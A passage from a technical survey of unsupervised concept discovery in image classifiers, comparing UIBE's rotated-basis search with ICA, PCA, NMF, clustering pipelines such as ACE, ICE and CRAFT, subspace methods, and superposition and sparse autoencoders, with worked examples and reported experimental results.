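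| Directions | Mean angle | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, trained on labels | 85.7° | 3.8° | 45.5° | 99.5° |
| VGG16, trained on labels | 88.2° | 2.8° | 57.7° | 100.0° |
| Random | 90° | 2.5° | about 79° | about 101° |

An average near 90 degrees is therefore weak evidence that concepts are perpendicular, because 660 meaningless directions would also average near 90 degrees. The detectors are further from perpendicular than random directions are. With 217,470 pairs, the average angle between random directions would typically be within a hundredth of a degree of 90, so the ResNet18 average, which is 4.3 degrees below 90, is not due to chance. The smallest angles are not due to chance either. Two directions 45.5 degrees apart have a cosine of 0.7, and UIBE could not include both in one basis.

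The largest angles are no wider than chance would produce, so there is no sign that these networks push exclusive objects further apart than a right angle. This supports UIBE's treatment of exclusive concepts. But the test covers only objects and parts, so it doesn't show how the networks arrange small groups such as colours.

A softer version of the requirement would fit these measurements better. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), which studies language models, adds a penalty on the squared inner products between directions. The penalty pushes the directions towards right angles but allows exceptions where the data require them.

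### Parts and wholes

Some concepts, such as a car and its wheels, are neither independent nor mutually exclusive. Doumanoglou and colleagues point out that a patch showing a wheel may also trigger the car detector, and that the embedding of a car may have positive components along the wheel and door directions. They acknowledge that their method doesn't handle this case.

Even if a network represents "car" and "wheel" along perpendicular directions c and h, the sparsity criterion can favour a different pair. Suppose that 10 per cent of patches show a car's body and have the embedding c, 5 per cent show its wheel and have the embedding c + h, and the rest are zero. Detectors along c and h both activate on every wheel patch. Rotating the two directions by 45 degrees gives (c − h)/√2 and (c + h)/√2. Body patches project to 0.71 on both new directions, while wheel patches project to 0 on the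 first and 1.41 on the second. With a shared threshold of 2.5 after standardisation, the first detector activates only on the body and the second only on the wheel. The codes are sparser, but neither detector covers the whole car.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) shows a closely related effect in sparse autoencoders. Its toy model has four features, represented by perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. One feature is present in a quarter of the examples and each of the others in 5 per cent. When all four occurred independently, an autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one of the rare features could occur only together with the common one, the autoencoder no longer learned the two separately. It could lower its sparsity penalty by reconstructing both with one active entry in its code instead of two. The common feature's detector then missed exactly the examples that contained the rare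 one.

### When every rotation gets the same score

Suppose the concepts really are perpendicular. An engineer can recover their directions from the embeddings alone only if the directions are *identifiable*, meaning that the data and the assumptions together allow only one answer. The order of the directions doesn't matter, since the detectors have no names yet.

The sparsity criterion cannot single out one basis if the data follow a Gaussian distribution (a multidimensional bell curve) and have been whitened. *Whitening* is a linear transformation that gives a cloud of points the same variance in every direction and removes all correlations. After whitening, the density of a Gaussian cloud at a point x is proportional to e^(−|x|²/2), which depends only on the distance from the centre, so the cloud looks the same from every angle. The projections onto any set of perpendicular directions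 are independent, and each follows a standard bell curve.

UIBE's four losses depend only on b, M and the distribution of these projections, so every rotation gets the same score. The search would still return a basis, because with a finite number of patches some rotations score slightly better by chance, and gradient descent would move toward them. After whitening, then, any real preference for one basis has to come from non-Gaussian structure.

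UIBE doesn't whiten the embeddings, and its standardisation doesn't remove correlations, so the search could favour some rotations of an unwhitened Gaussian cloud over others. But this bias would reflect only variances and correlations, which may be unrelated to concepts.

Real embeddings are not Gaussian, partly because the rectifier leaves no negative entries. A rare but distinct concept also makes the distribution less Gaussian, because it separates a small group of patches from the rest along its own direction. A direction that mixes many independent concepts sums their contributions, so the values along it tend towards a Gaussian distribution.

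*Independent component analysis* (ICA), a classical method that looks for directions with independent projections, relies on this difference. Leemann and colleagues restate its guarantee for concept discovery. Suppose that each embedding is x = As, where s contains as many underlying quantities as x has dimensions and A is any invertible matrix. If the quantities are independent, all of them vary, and at most one is Gaussian, then any linear transformation of x whose outputs are independent recovers the original quantities, up to their order and scale. The guarantee fails with two Gaussian quantities because, once scaled to equal variance, they can be rotated into mixtures that are also independent.

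Unlike UIBE, the theorem doesn't require perpendicular writing directions. But it applies to methods that reach independence, and UIBE optimises a different score, so the theorem doesn't imply that the rotation with the lowest UIBE loss is the right one.

Independence is also hard to satisfy. If a patch can't show both a car and a tree, the two concepts are dependent, though only weakly if both are rare. When two exclusive concepts each appear in a share p of the patches, their correlation is −p/(1 − p), which is about −0.01 for p = 1 per cent but −0.5 for p = one third. Concepts that tend to occur together, such as cars and roads, can be much more strongly correlated.

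Leemann and colleagues measured how such correlations affect ICA. They trained a small classifier with a six-dimensional embedding on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. Six known factors determine each picture. They scored each set of directions from 0 to 1 by how exclusively each direction matched one factor. With no correlations, ICA scored 0.65 and the natural axes scored 0.29. When they correlated just one pair of factors, the colours of the floor and the background, ICA's score for the whole set fell to 0.31.

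Their own alternative uses extra information from the pixels. It looks for directions whose projections depend on separate regions of the image. They prove that this identifies the factors however the factors are distributed, provided each one changes different pixels. In the correlated case above, the method scored 0.39. The condition suits a bird's head and wings, but not "car" and "red", since a car's colour and shape affect the same pixels.

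### What the impossibility theorem rules out

A well-known theorem seems to show that no unsupervised method can single out one basis. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) consider images generated from two or more independent factors, such as position and colour. They prove that these factors can always be replaced, in infinitely many ways, by new ones that have the same distribution and produce the same images, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones. A method that uses only the images can't determine which set of factors is the real one, and a representation that separates one set mixes up the other.

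Gaussian factors can be replaced by simply rotating them. The theorem also covers factors without rotational symmetry, such as ones spread evenly between 0 and 1. One possible way to replace these is to transform each factor so that it follows a Gaussian distribution, rotate the results, and then undo the transformation.

This construction is nonlinear, which limits how the theorem applies to a frozen network. An engineer looking for directions has already fixed the embeddings and allows only linear combinations of them. A nonlinear replacement of the factors doesn't correspond to another set of directions, so it isn't a candidate answer. The guarantee for ICA holds in the linear setting, and Locatello and colleagues contrast it with the nonlinear case. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that post-hoc methods must fail.

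The theorem does show that the success of these methods has to depend on assumptions the engineer adds to the images, such as that concepts lie along straight directions and that they are sparse. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) explains that the theorem concerns arbitrary data, while real images may have structure that favours one solution, but that a method still needs either built-in assumptions that match this structure or some form of supervision. The networks in the UIBE experiments already had some supervision because they were trained with class labels. These labels can shape the embeddings around the concepts that separate the classes, even if nobody outlined those concepts.

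In the same paper's experiments, Locatello and colleagues trained over 12,000 models with six unsupervised methods on seven datasets, using 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without labels. These networks were trained from scratch rather than made by rotating a frozen one, so the numbers don't apply to UIBE. But UIBE's developers also relied on labels to choose its settings.

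Every UIBE search starts from the natural axes, so two runs may agree even if the data don't single out one basis. A better test would be to start from several random rotations and compare the resulting directions.

### Features that always occur together

No choice of score can separate two features that always occur together in the same proportion. Suppose a network represents "tyre" along one direction and "rim" along another, but every patch contains equal amounts of both. The embeddings then vary only along the sum of the two directions, and nothing in them shows how to split that sum. Labels wouldn't help, because each patch would have the same label for both concepts.

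Leemann and colleagues saw signs of this in their classifier. When they strengthened the correlation between the two colours further, ICA's score rose again, from 0.31 to 0.41. They attribute this recovery to the two colours starting to act as a single factor, which made the problem easier because there were fewer factors to find. They also describe a version of the ambiguity for pixel-based methods. If two factors called "left sky" and "right sky" always affect the image with the same relative strength, a method could just as well divide the sky into upper and lower halves.

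A few cases in which two features occur apart would make it possible in principle to separate them, but the sparsity criterion may still favour merging them. If tyre and rim appear together in 99 of 100 cases, separate detectors both respond in those 99, which adds 1 bit of entropy each time. A single merged detector avoids this added entropy. An engineer can make separation more likely by adding photographs in which the features occur apart, as long as the network itself distinguishes them.

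### Three objects and three colours

Objects and colours raise a different problem, because the sparsity criterion may combine them even though they are easy to separate. Doumanoglou and colleagues motivate UIBE by observing that a patch gets one yes from each group of mutually exclusive concepts, so a patch of a red car gets one from the objects and one from the colours. But the losses don't take groups into account, and they are lower for a basis that gives fewer yeses in total. The argument that follows is based on UIBE's formulas and is not a published result.

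Suppose that every patch shows a car, a tree or a person in red, green or blue, and that the nine combinations are equally common. With six detectors, one for each object and each colour, exactly two activate per patch. If each detector is either fully on or fully off, the entropy is 1 bit. With nine detectors for pairs, such as "red car" and "blue tree", only one activates, and the entropy is 0. With the weights from 2023, the sparsity and activation losses total 2 per patch for the six detectors and 0 for the nine. Sparsity alone therefore favours the pair detectors.

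Perpendicular directions rule out this solution, at least in its simplest form. If the network writes the six concepts along six perpendicular directions of length one, the embedding of a red car is e_car + e_red, and the natural direction for detecting it is (e_car + e_red)/√2. The direction for a red tree is (e_tree + e_red)/√2. Their inner product is ½, so they are only 60 degrees apart and can't belong to the same orthogonal basis. (If the layer has dimensions that these patches don't use, nine perpendicular detectors could imitate the pairs by tilting into them. Their projections would be weaker, but standardisation would make up for that.)

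Requiring perpendicular directions doesn't guarantee that the sparsity criterion will select the six original concepts. If we pair car with red, tree with green, and person with blue, and rotate each pair of directions by 45 degrees, we get (e_car + e_red)/√2 and (e_car − e_red)/√2, and likewise for the other two pairs. These six directions are still perpendicular. With a shared threshold of 1 after standardisation, the detector along (e_car + e_red)/√2 returns yes only for red cars, and the one along (e_car − e_red)/√2 returns yes only for cars that aren't red. The other pairs work the same way, so every patch again gets exactly one yes.

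| Detectors | Yeses per patch | Entropy with firm answers | Perpendicular | Gap between threshold and nearest projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six objects and colours | 2 | 1 bit | Yes | 1.06 |
| Nine pairs | 1 | 0 | No | 0.75 |
| Six turned directions | 1 | 0 | Yes | 0.50 |

The last column gives the gap in standard deviations, with the threshold halfway between the projections that should get a yes and the rest. This gap favours the original concepts, because their projections lie furthest from the threshold and so they can give firm answers with a larger M and a smaller margin loss. When we choose the best b and M for each set and include the margin loss, the total is about 3.9 for the nine pairs and 4.8 for the six concepts. The six turned directions score slightly better than the six concepts, by less than 0.2.

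A difference that small could be reversed in practice, for instance by the quotas in the inactive classifier loss. With only six detectors and τ = 0.9, each detector needs 15 per cent of the patches, but red cars make up just 11 per cent. In a basis of 512 detectors, the quota is far too low to protect the original concepts.

Real layers hold many more concepts than the example, and those concepts vary in how common and how strong they are, so the example shows only that the preferred basis can be the wrong one. The sparse codes that Doumanoglou and colleagues measured don't show which kind of basis a real search finds, because a code with two yeses could stand for "car" and "red" or for two mixtures of other things.

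Researchers working on sparse autoencoders have proposed ways to detect such mixtures. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalises directions that a second autoencoder can rebuild from a few ingredients. This should count against the nine pairs, since each is the sum of two of six shared ingredients. *C²R* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the average of each direction's highest cosine with any other direction. The nine pairs would score 0.5. But the six concepts and the six turned directions would both score 0, because the directions in each set are perpendicular, so an engineer couldn't use this measure to tell "red" from "a car that isn't red".

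## How do factorisation and clustering methods choose their directions?

Most unsupervised methods look for directions that reconstruct the embeddings well, and sparse detections are at best a by-product. Take n patch embeddings and write them as the rows of a matrix X with D columns. A *factorisation* approximates this matrix by a product:

X ≈ UV

Each of the k rows of V is a direction, and each row of U is a patch's code, which lists how much of each direction is needed to rebuild that patch. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that principal component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation and k-means clustering all minimise the same squared error, |X − UV|², and differ only in the constraints they put on U and V.

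The constraints matter because the error alone doesn't determine a basis. For any invertible k × k matrix R, the product (UR⁻¹)(RV) equals UV, so we can mix the directions in V using R and undo the mixing in the codes U without changing the error.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most. It subtracts the mean embedding, computes the covariance matrix Σ, and finds the unit vector w that maximises the variance wᵀΣw. Each further direction maximises the remaining variance while staying perpendicular to the earlier ones. The solutions are eigenvectors of Σ, the vectors that Σ scales without turning. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no other set of k directions reconstructs the centred embeddings with a smaller squared error than the first k.

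On the three patches A = (1, 1), B = (1, −1) and C = (0, 0), which stand for grass, sand and neither, the variance is 0.22 along the first natural axis and 0.67 along the second, and the covariance is zero. PCA therefore returns the natural axes. Its top direction, the second axis, contrasts the two concepts, giving 1 for grass, −1 for sand and 0 for the empty patch. The other direction gives the same value for grass and sand. The concept directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 each have a variance of 0.44. PCA can't return them as a pair because the projections onto them are correlated, and PCA always returns directions whose projections are uncorrelated.

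PCA also ranks rare concepts low because they contribute little variance. If a concept appears in 0.2 per cent of patches and adds one unit along its own direction, it contributes a variance of about 0.002. A change in lighting with a variance of 1 contributes about 500 times as much. A feature that never changes contributes no variance. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which PCA may not identify as important if it appears in every photograph analysed. PCA's reconstructions of embeddings can also contain negative entries, which a rectified layer never produces.

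### Non-negative matrix factorisation

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) requires every entry of U and V to be zero or positive. It can therefore add directions together but not subtract them, which favours directions that describe parts of things. The embeddings must also be non-negative, as they are after a rectifier. NMF can't handle patch B, because no sum of non-negative numbers equals −1.

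The usual algorithm alternates between fixing the parts to find the best non-negative amounts for each patch and fixing the amounts to improve the parts. Each of these problems is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one, but the joint problem isn't convex. The algorithm therefore ends in a local minimum that can depend on its starting point.

Suppose a layer has three units, and the network represents grass as (2, 1, 0) and sand as (0, 1, 2). Some patches show grass, some sand, and some both. In non-negative matrix factorisation with k = 2, only these two parts (up to scale) reconstruct every patch exactly. Any exact pair must lie in the plane that the patches span, and every vector in that plane with no negative entries is a non-negative mixture of grass and sand. PCA without centring would instead give one direction for grass and sand together, (1, 1, 1), and another for the contrast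 between them, (1, 0, −1).

The example works because grass and sand each use a unit that the other doesn't. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes the geometry using a *cone*, the set of all embeddings that one can build by adding non-negative amounts of the parts. NMF searches for a cone with k edges that fits around the cloud of embeddings. If grass and sand each use all three units, slightly wider cones can fit the same cloud equally well, and nothing in NMF favours the one whose edges are the concepts.

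With k = 3, the three single units also reconstruct every patch perfectly. For example, (2, 1, 0) is two of the first unit plus one of the second. In any rectified layer, NMF can return the natural basis with zero error when the number of parts equals the number of dimensions, so it needs far fewer parts than dimensions to find anything new.

NMF also can't adopt UIBE's requirement that directions be perpendicular without losing the ability to represent concepts that share units. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if no unit is positive in both, so each unit could contribute to at most one direction.

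### Clustering

K-means clustering looks for dense groups of embeddings. It starts with k centres, assigns each embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. As a factorisation, it requires each row of U to be one-hot, so each patch is reconstructed as a single centre.

With three clusters, k-means can recover the three patches as centres, and (1, 1) and (1, −1) are exactly the directions for grass and sand. It does less well when concepts combine, because a patch D = (2, 0) that shows both grass and sand would need a fourth cluster, whose direction (1, 0) matches neither concept's direction. Ten concepts that can occur in any combination would need up to 1,024 clusters. K-means also compares distances and ignores angles, so it may put faint and strong examples of one concept in separate clusters, although both lie along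 the same direction.

Fel and colleagues compared the three methods on the penultimate layers of three networks, using ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show, with 16,000 images per class. They also repeated each search on different subsets of the images, matched up the directions and measured how much they differed. The results for ResNet50 were:

| Method | Relative reconstruction error | Share of zeros in the codes | Change between subsets |
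|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

NMF reconstructs almost as well as PCA, and nearly half the entries in its codes are zero. PCA's directions change the most between subsets of the data, probably in part because a small change in the data can rotate two directions with nearly equal variance within the plane they span. A method could return the same uninterpretable directions every time, so stability is not evidence that the directions are meaningful.

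### Independent component analysis

ICA looks for non-Gaussian projections rather than large variance. Its most common algorithm, FastICA, works as follows:

1. Subtract the mean from the embeddings and whiten them, which gives vectors z.
2. Choose a set of perpendicular directions at random in the whitened space.
3. Replace each direction w by the average of z·tanh(w·z) over all patches, minus w times the average of 1 − tanh²(w·z).
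4. Make the directions perpendicular and of length one again, and repeat from step 3 until they stop turning.

The third step finds directions w along which the average of log cosh(w·z) is as far as possible, at least locally, from its value for a bell curve, about 0.375. Log cosh grows like a square near zero and like a straight line further out, so a few extreme values don't dominate the average. Undoing the whitening converts these directions into directions in the original space, which are generally not perpendicular. The algorithm doesn't always converge, and *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) rescaled the embeddings of language models to length one to make it more reliable.

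If the patches A, B, C and D are equally common, grass and sand occur independently. Every direction then has the same variance, so PCA can't distinguish between them. The average of log cosh is 0.43 for the concept directions and 0.39 for the natural axes, so ICA correctly chooses the concept directions. Without patch D, grass and sand are correlated, and ICA can't choose the concept directions because, like PCA, it returns uncorrelated projections. Leemann and colleagues found the same weakness in larger experiments, where a single correlated pair of factors damaged the whole result.

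For rare concepts, this goal largely agrees with seeking sparse codes. If a concept is either present or absent and appears in 1 per cent of patches, its standardised projection is about −0.1 where it is absent and about 10 where it is present. The average of log cosh is then 0.10, far below the bell curve's value. A detector on this direction would return yes for 1 per cent of patches, which also fits UIBE's objective.

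For common concepts, the goals favour different directions. A concept in half of the patches scores 0.43, so ICA favours its direction even though its detector returns yes half the time. With the four patches and a threshold of 0.5, the detectors for grass and sand return four yeses and those for the natural axes return two, so choosing the basis with fewer yeses gives the wrong one. Between these and rare concepts, ICA can miss a concept altogether. One that appears in about 22 per cent of patches has nearly the same average as a bell curve, so this version of the score can't distinguish it from a meaningless mixture.

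The methods also measure sparsity differently. ICA scores each direction separately, by how its projections are distributed over all patches. UIBE's entropy compares the detectors' responses to a single patch, so it penalises two detectors that respond to the same patch even if each responds to few patches overall.

### From clusters of image pieces to concepts

Besides a list of directions, an engineer who wants to explain a classifier needs to know which pictures to collect, what each direction responds to, and whether the network uses it. Several groups have built complete procedures for this around clustering and factorisation.

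*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, which automates Kim and colleagues' concept activation vectors. ACE cuts each of 50 photographs of one class into pieces of similar colour and texture, at three levels of detail (15, 50 and 80 pieces). It pads every piece with grey to the size of a full image and runs it through the network. K-means then sorts the resulting activations into 25 clusters. ACE keeps the 40 pieces closest to each centre and discards clusters that are too small or come from only a few photographs. It then trains a concept activation vector for each remaining cluster and scores its importance for the class as Kim and colleagues do.

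For the class "basketball" in the Inception-V3 network, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training photographs and found jerseys in 48 of them. The pipeline is still in use, and *FastCAV* (2025) offers a faster way to compute its vectors.

ACE's weaknesses come mainly from cutting up the photographs. It cuts along colour and texture boundaries rather than using anything the network computes, so a concept that doesn't fill a region of its own can't become a cluster. A cut-out piece, such as a wheel on a grey background, is also unlike anything in the training data, and the network may respond to the grey. Ghorbani and colleagues report that ACE sometimes returns duplicates, such as separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, but they leave open whether the network represents these differently.

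### Factorising one class at a time

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) presents ICE, which applies NMF to all patch embeddings from photographs of one class, without cutting up the photographs. Because the class score is linear, as in Zhou and colleagues' decomposition, the importance of a part p is p·w_k, where w_k is the class vector, and it is the same for every photograph. ICE can also put the reconstructed embeddings back into the network to measure how much the predictions change.

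Zhang and colleagues tested whether people understand the parts better than PCA directions or k-means centres. They recruited 157 participants online and randomly assigned them to nine groups, one for each combination of three methods and three networks. In each trial, participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and picked the matching concept among five from the same class, each illustrated with example images. Each participant completed five practice trials and then 15 more. Zhang and colleagues excluded anyone who scored below 20 per cent, the score expected from guessing.

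| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet50, bird species | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three cases, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. In the first row, participants who saw PCA directions were as confident as the others, at 78 per cent, but they picked the right answer about half as often as those who saw NMF parts. So a person's sense that they understand a direction is weak evidence that they do. The study measured how recognisable the parts are, not whether each part stands for only one thing.

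*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) also uses NMF, but applies it to random crops of the photographs, averaging the embeddings over each crop. If a concept remains unclear, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. This is meant to separate concepts that merge in later layers, where images of the same class become more alike. Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the top and at the bottom of a photograph as different concepts. But ICE uses the same parts at every grid position, so this can happen only if the embeddings depend on position.

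CRAFT measures importance by interfering with the codes. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activation, and records the network's output Y. The importance of concept i is its *total Sobol index*:

S_i = E[Var(Y | all random factors except the i-th)] / Var(Y)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when every factor except the i-th is held fixed. It includes effects that concept i has only in combination with others. If the network's output doesn't depend on the concept, the index is zero. These changes range from removing a concept to leaving it intact, whereas Kim and colleagues' score uses a small step.

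### Singular vectors, then clusters

PCA-like directions can also be a starting point for later refinement. *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition* (Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues, 2023) averages each photograph's embeddings over the grid and applies the singular value decomposition (SVD) to the whole dataset. SVD gives the same directions as PCA if the mean is subtracted first. The paper's formula doesn't subtract it, so it ranks directions by average squared projection rather than variance. By that measure, all directions tie on the three patches.

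They replace this ranking with one based on the network's predictions. For each photograph, they multiply its projection onto a singular vector by the slope of the class score along that vector. They average this product over photographs of the class, subtract its average for all other classes, and divide by its standard deviation in the other classes. A vector ranks highly for "zebra" if its contribution to the zebra score is unusually large in photographs of zebras.

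The top vectors may still mix concepts. The one for "police van" responded to tyres and police graphics, but also to dogs' chests. Graziani and colleagues therefore take the photographs with the highest projections on a vector, cluster them, and use the centre of each cluster as a new direction. This separated the van from the dog and split another vector into directions for babies, teddy bears and necklaces. Unlike the original vectors, the new directions are not perpendicular to each other.

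To check that the network relies on the directions, they removed the five most important ones for each ImageNet class from Inception-V3. They removed a direction by zeroing the weights with the largest components in the concept vector (204 of 2,048 for "lionfish"). Accuracy fell from 92.0 to 78.5 per cent on training images and from 76.2 to 67.6 per cent on 1,000 validation images. Zeroing random weights reduced it only to 89 and 73.4 per cent.

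The network evidently depends more on the chosen weights than on random ones. But each weight belongs to a single unit, and each unit contributes to many directions, so the experiment damages more than the concept being tested. A stricter comparison would have zeroed other units that are equally active for the class.

### Concepts with several dimensions

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept, as with faces seen from the front and in profile. Suppose a network represents a wheel seen from the side as (1, 0) and one seen from the front as (0, 1). A detector along the diagonal gives a projection of 0.71 for both, so it responds to each view but cannot distinguish them. If we instead define "wheel" as the whole plane, we can measure its presence by the length of the embedding's component in that plane, which is 1 in both cases.

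*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (Vielhaben, Blücher and Strodthoff, 2023) defines each concept as a subspace, with as many dimensions as the data require. It finds the subspaces with a two-step method from *Sparse Subspace Clustering* (2012). The first step writes each embedding as a combination of as few other embeddings as possible, which usually takes fewer terms when those embeddings come from the same subspace. The second step links embeddings that appear in each other's combinations and divides the resulting network into groups, so two embeddings can be in the same group without being close together. MCD then applies PCA within each group to get a basis for its subspace.

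They measure how much of a class the concepts explain with a *completeness score*:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² / |w|²

Here w is the class vector and w⊥ is its component perpendicular to all the concepts. If η = 0.5, half of the class vector's squared length lies within the space that the concepts span. In the paper's experiments, MCD reached a given score with fewer concepts than methods that use single directions. But this comparison favours MCD, because a ten-dimensional subspace counts as one concept. A single concept that covered all D dimensions of the feature space would score 1 without explaining anything.

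Their results on right angles are more directly relevant to UIBE. For ten ImageNet classes, they covered up the regions belonging to each concept, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how the network's accuracy fell. With PCA, and with a version of MCD that forces its subspaces to be perpendicular, accuracy stopped falling after the first concept. Both had found only one relevant concept per class, while ordinary MCD found several. Part of the gap may come from how they enforce right angles, which leaves the first subspace whole but keeps only the parts of later ones that don't overlap with it.

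*Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) keeps perpendicular subspaces but chooses them by their effect on the prediction. An attribution method first assigns each embedding x a vector c that measures how strongly each unit's activation counts towards the output. The paper's first method, PRCA, then finds a matrix U of d perpendicular directions that maximises the average of xᵀUUᵀc, the share of the output that passes through the subspace. The best directions are the top eigenvectors of the average of xcᵀ + cxᵀ. Replacing c with x would give PCA without centring, but using c excludes directions that have high variance and no influence on the output. The second method, DRSA, divides the whole space into K perpendicular subspaces intended to capture different parts of the network's strategy.

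Subspaces are harder to use as detectors than single directions. The length of an embedding's component in a subspace has no sign, so an embedding and its opposite get the same value. A subspace also gives an engineer no single direction for strengthening or weakening the concept. The engineer must also decide how many dimensions a concept can have before it becomes a mixture of several.

### Rebuilding embeddings or sorting them

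Doumanoglou and colleagues contrast their approach, UIBE, with methods that learn directions by reconstructing embeddings. UIBE instead assigns each embedding to detectors. Reconstruction couldn't guide its search for D perpendicular directions, because every rotation of them reconstructs every embedding perfectly.

The two goals weight the same data differently. Squared error depends on size, so an error of 10 units in the background adds as much to the total as 100 errors of one unit along a faint concept. The concept that appears in 0.2 per cent of patches has 500 times less variance than the lighting, so PCA ranked it far lower. UIBE standardises each projection, which puts the patches containing that concept 22 standard deviations above the mean. Assignment can therefore find small or rare concepts, provided they separate clearly from everything else.

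Reconstruction methods can be checked for what they leave out by putting their reconstructions back into the network. When Zhang and colleagues did this with ICE, accuracy fell by 2 to 5 per cent with 30 or more NMF parts or PCA directions per class, so the reconstructions kept most of the information the classifier needs. Sparse yes-or-no codes can't be checked this way, because a code records only that "grass" is present, while the next layer's output depends on how much. Detectors could divide the patches neatly while the network bases its decision on something else. For this reason, the 2025 successor to UIBE also uses the network's predictions during the search.

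K-means assigns each patch to a cluster and uses that cluster's centre as the patch's reconstruction. This allows only one concept per patch, whereas UIBE's detectors can detect several or none.

### One class or all of them

ACE, ICE and CRAFT search within one class at a time. This makes the problem smaller, because ten or so directions can describe what photographs of zebras have in common. Each direction is also tied to a class whose predictions it may explain. CRAFT selects the images that the network assigns to the class, so it needs no labels and includes images the network misclassifies. In one example, a ResNet50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". The concepts behind the decision were dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shovelling.

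The drawback is that every class gets its own list of directions. With ten parts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, ICE would produce 10,000 directions in a layer with 2,048 dimensions, and many would be duplicates for common things like sky or grass. An engineer who wants to know which classes rely on grass has to match the duplicates herself. A class-wise search can also miss features that all the images in a class share, such as the dog's head that PCA overlooks. If the head adds 3 units along some direction, it creates a variance of 0.81 when one photograph in ten shows a dog, but none when they all do. NMF is less affected because it doesn't subtract the mean.

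UIBE searches all images together, so it can use one "grass" detector for lawns, football pitches and zebras. Graziani and colleagues compute singular vectors for the whole dataset, then rank them separately for each class. MCD can search all classes together or one at a time, depending on the images the engineer supplies. Searching all classes together divides the directions among many more concepts, so a detail that matters for only one class may not get a direction.

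Whether a method analyses one class or all classes also affects whether perpendicular directions are reasonable. Concepts within a class, such as a dog's ears and muzzle, tend to appear together, and Vielhaben and colleagues' results suggest that perpendicular directions suit them badly. Fel and colleagues also consider PCA's perpendicular directions unsuitable for images of a single class in a late layer, where the network has gathered them into one group. They add that the same constraint can be of interest when studying all classes at once. UIBE uses it in this way.

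## What changes when there are more directions than dimensions?

In a layer with D dimensions, UIBE has at most D directions for everything the network recognises across all images. The last layer of ResNet18 has 512 dimensions, while Broden alone lists 1,197 concepts. If a network represents more concepts than its layer has dimensions, no basis of D directions can give each concept its own direction.

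### Superposition

A network can fit more concepts into a layer than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. Elhage and colleagues explored this in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an embedding as a sum of concept directions, each multiplied by the amount of its concept. A D-dimensional space has room for only D perpendicular directions, so with more concepts than that, some directions must overlap. Projecting the embedding onto one concept's direction then also picks up part of every overlapping concept that is present, an error called *interference*.

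The smallest case has two concepts in one dimension. Suppose the network writes grass as +1 and sand as −1, so that the layer's single number h is the amount of grass minus the amount of sand. A patch of grass gives h = 1, and the rectified readings max(h, 0) and max(−h, 0) correctly return 1 for grass and 0 for sand. A patch with equal amounts of both gives h = 0, so both readings wrongly return 0. But if each concept appears independently in 1 per cent of patches, they coincide in only one patch in 10,000. A linear reading can only scale and shift h, so any sand in a patch changes its estimate of the grass. Shi and colleagues note that a linear reading leaves at least half of the variance of each concept unexplained, even if the concepts are very rare.

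In a wide layer, the overlaps can be much smaller. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.044. Suppose a network uses 10,000 random directions and writes one unit along the direction of each concept that is present. With three concepts present, the interference on an absent concept is typically 0.08, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 almost never gives a false positive. With 100 concepts present, the interference grows to 0.44, and about 1,300 absent concepts exceed the threshold. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at once, which is also the basis for expecting sparse codes in UIBE.

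The width an embedding needs also depends on how we read concepts from it. According to the survey, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active concepts needs a width that grows nearly as k². Sparse optimisation, which searches for a short list of concepts that explains the embedding, can succeed with a width proportional to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is not proof of superposition. As Shi and colleagues point out, perpendicular concept directions also produce such units if they don't line up with the layer's axes. UIBE's rotation can correct that misalignment but not superposition, because rotating the axes doesn't change the angles between the concept directions.

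### Sparse autoencoders

To describe a layer in superposition, we need an *overcomplete dictionary*, a set of M directions with M greater than D, of which each embedding uses only a few. Researchers usually learn one by training a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) on the frozen network's embeddings. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as follows, with x for the embedding:

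z = S(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = |x − x̂|²

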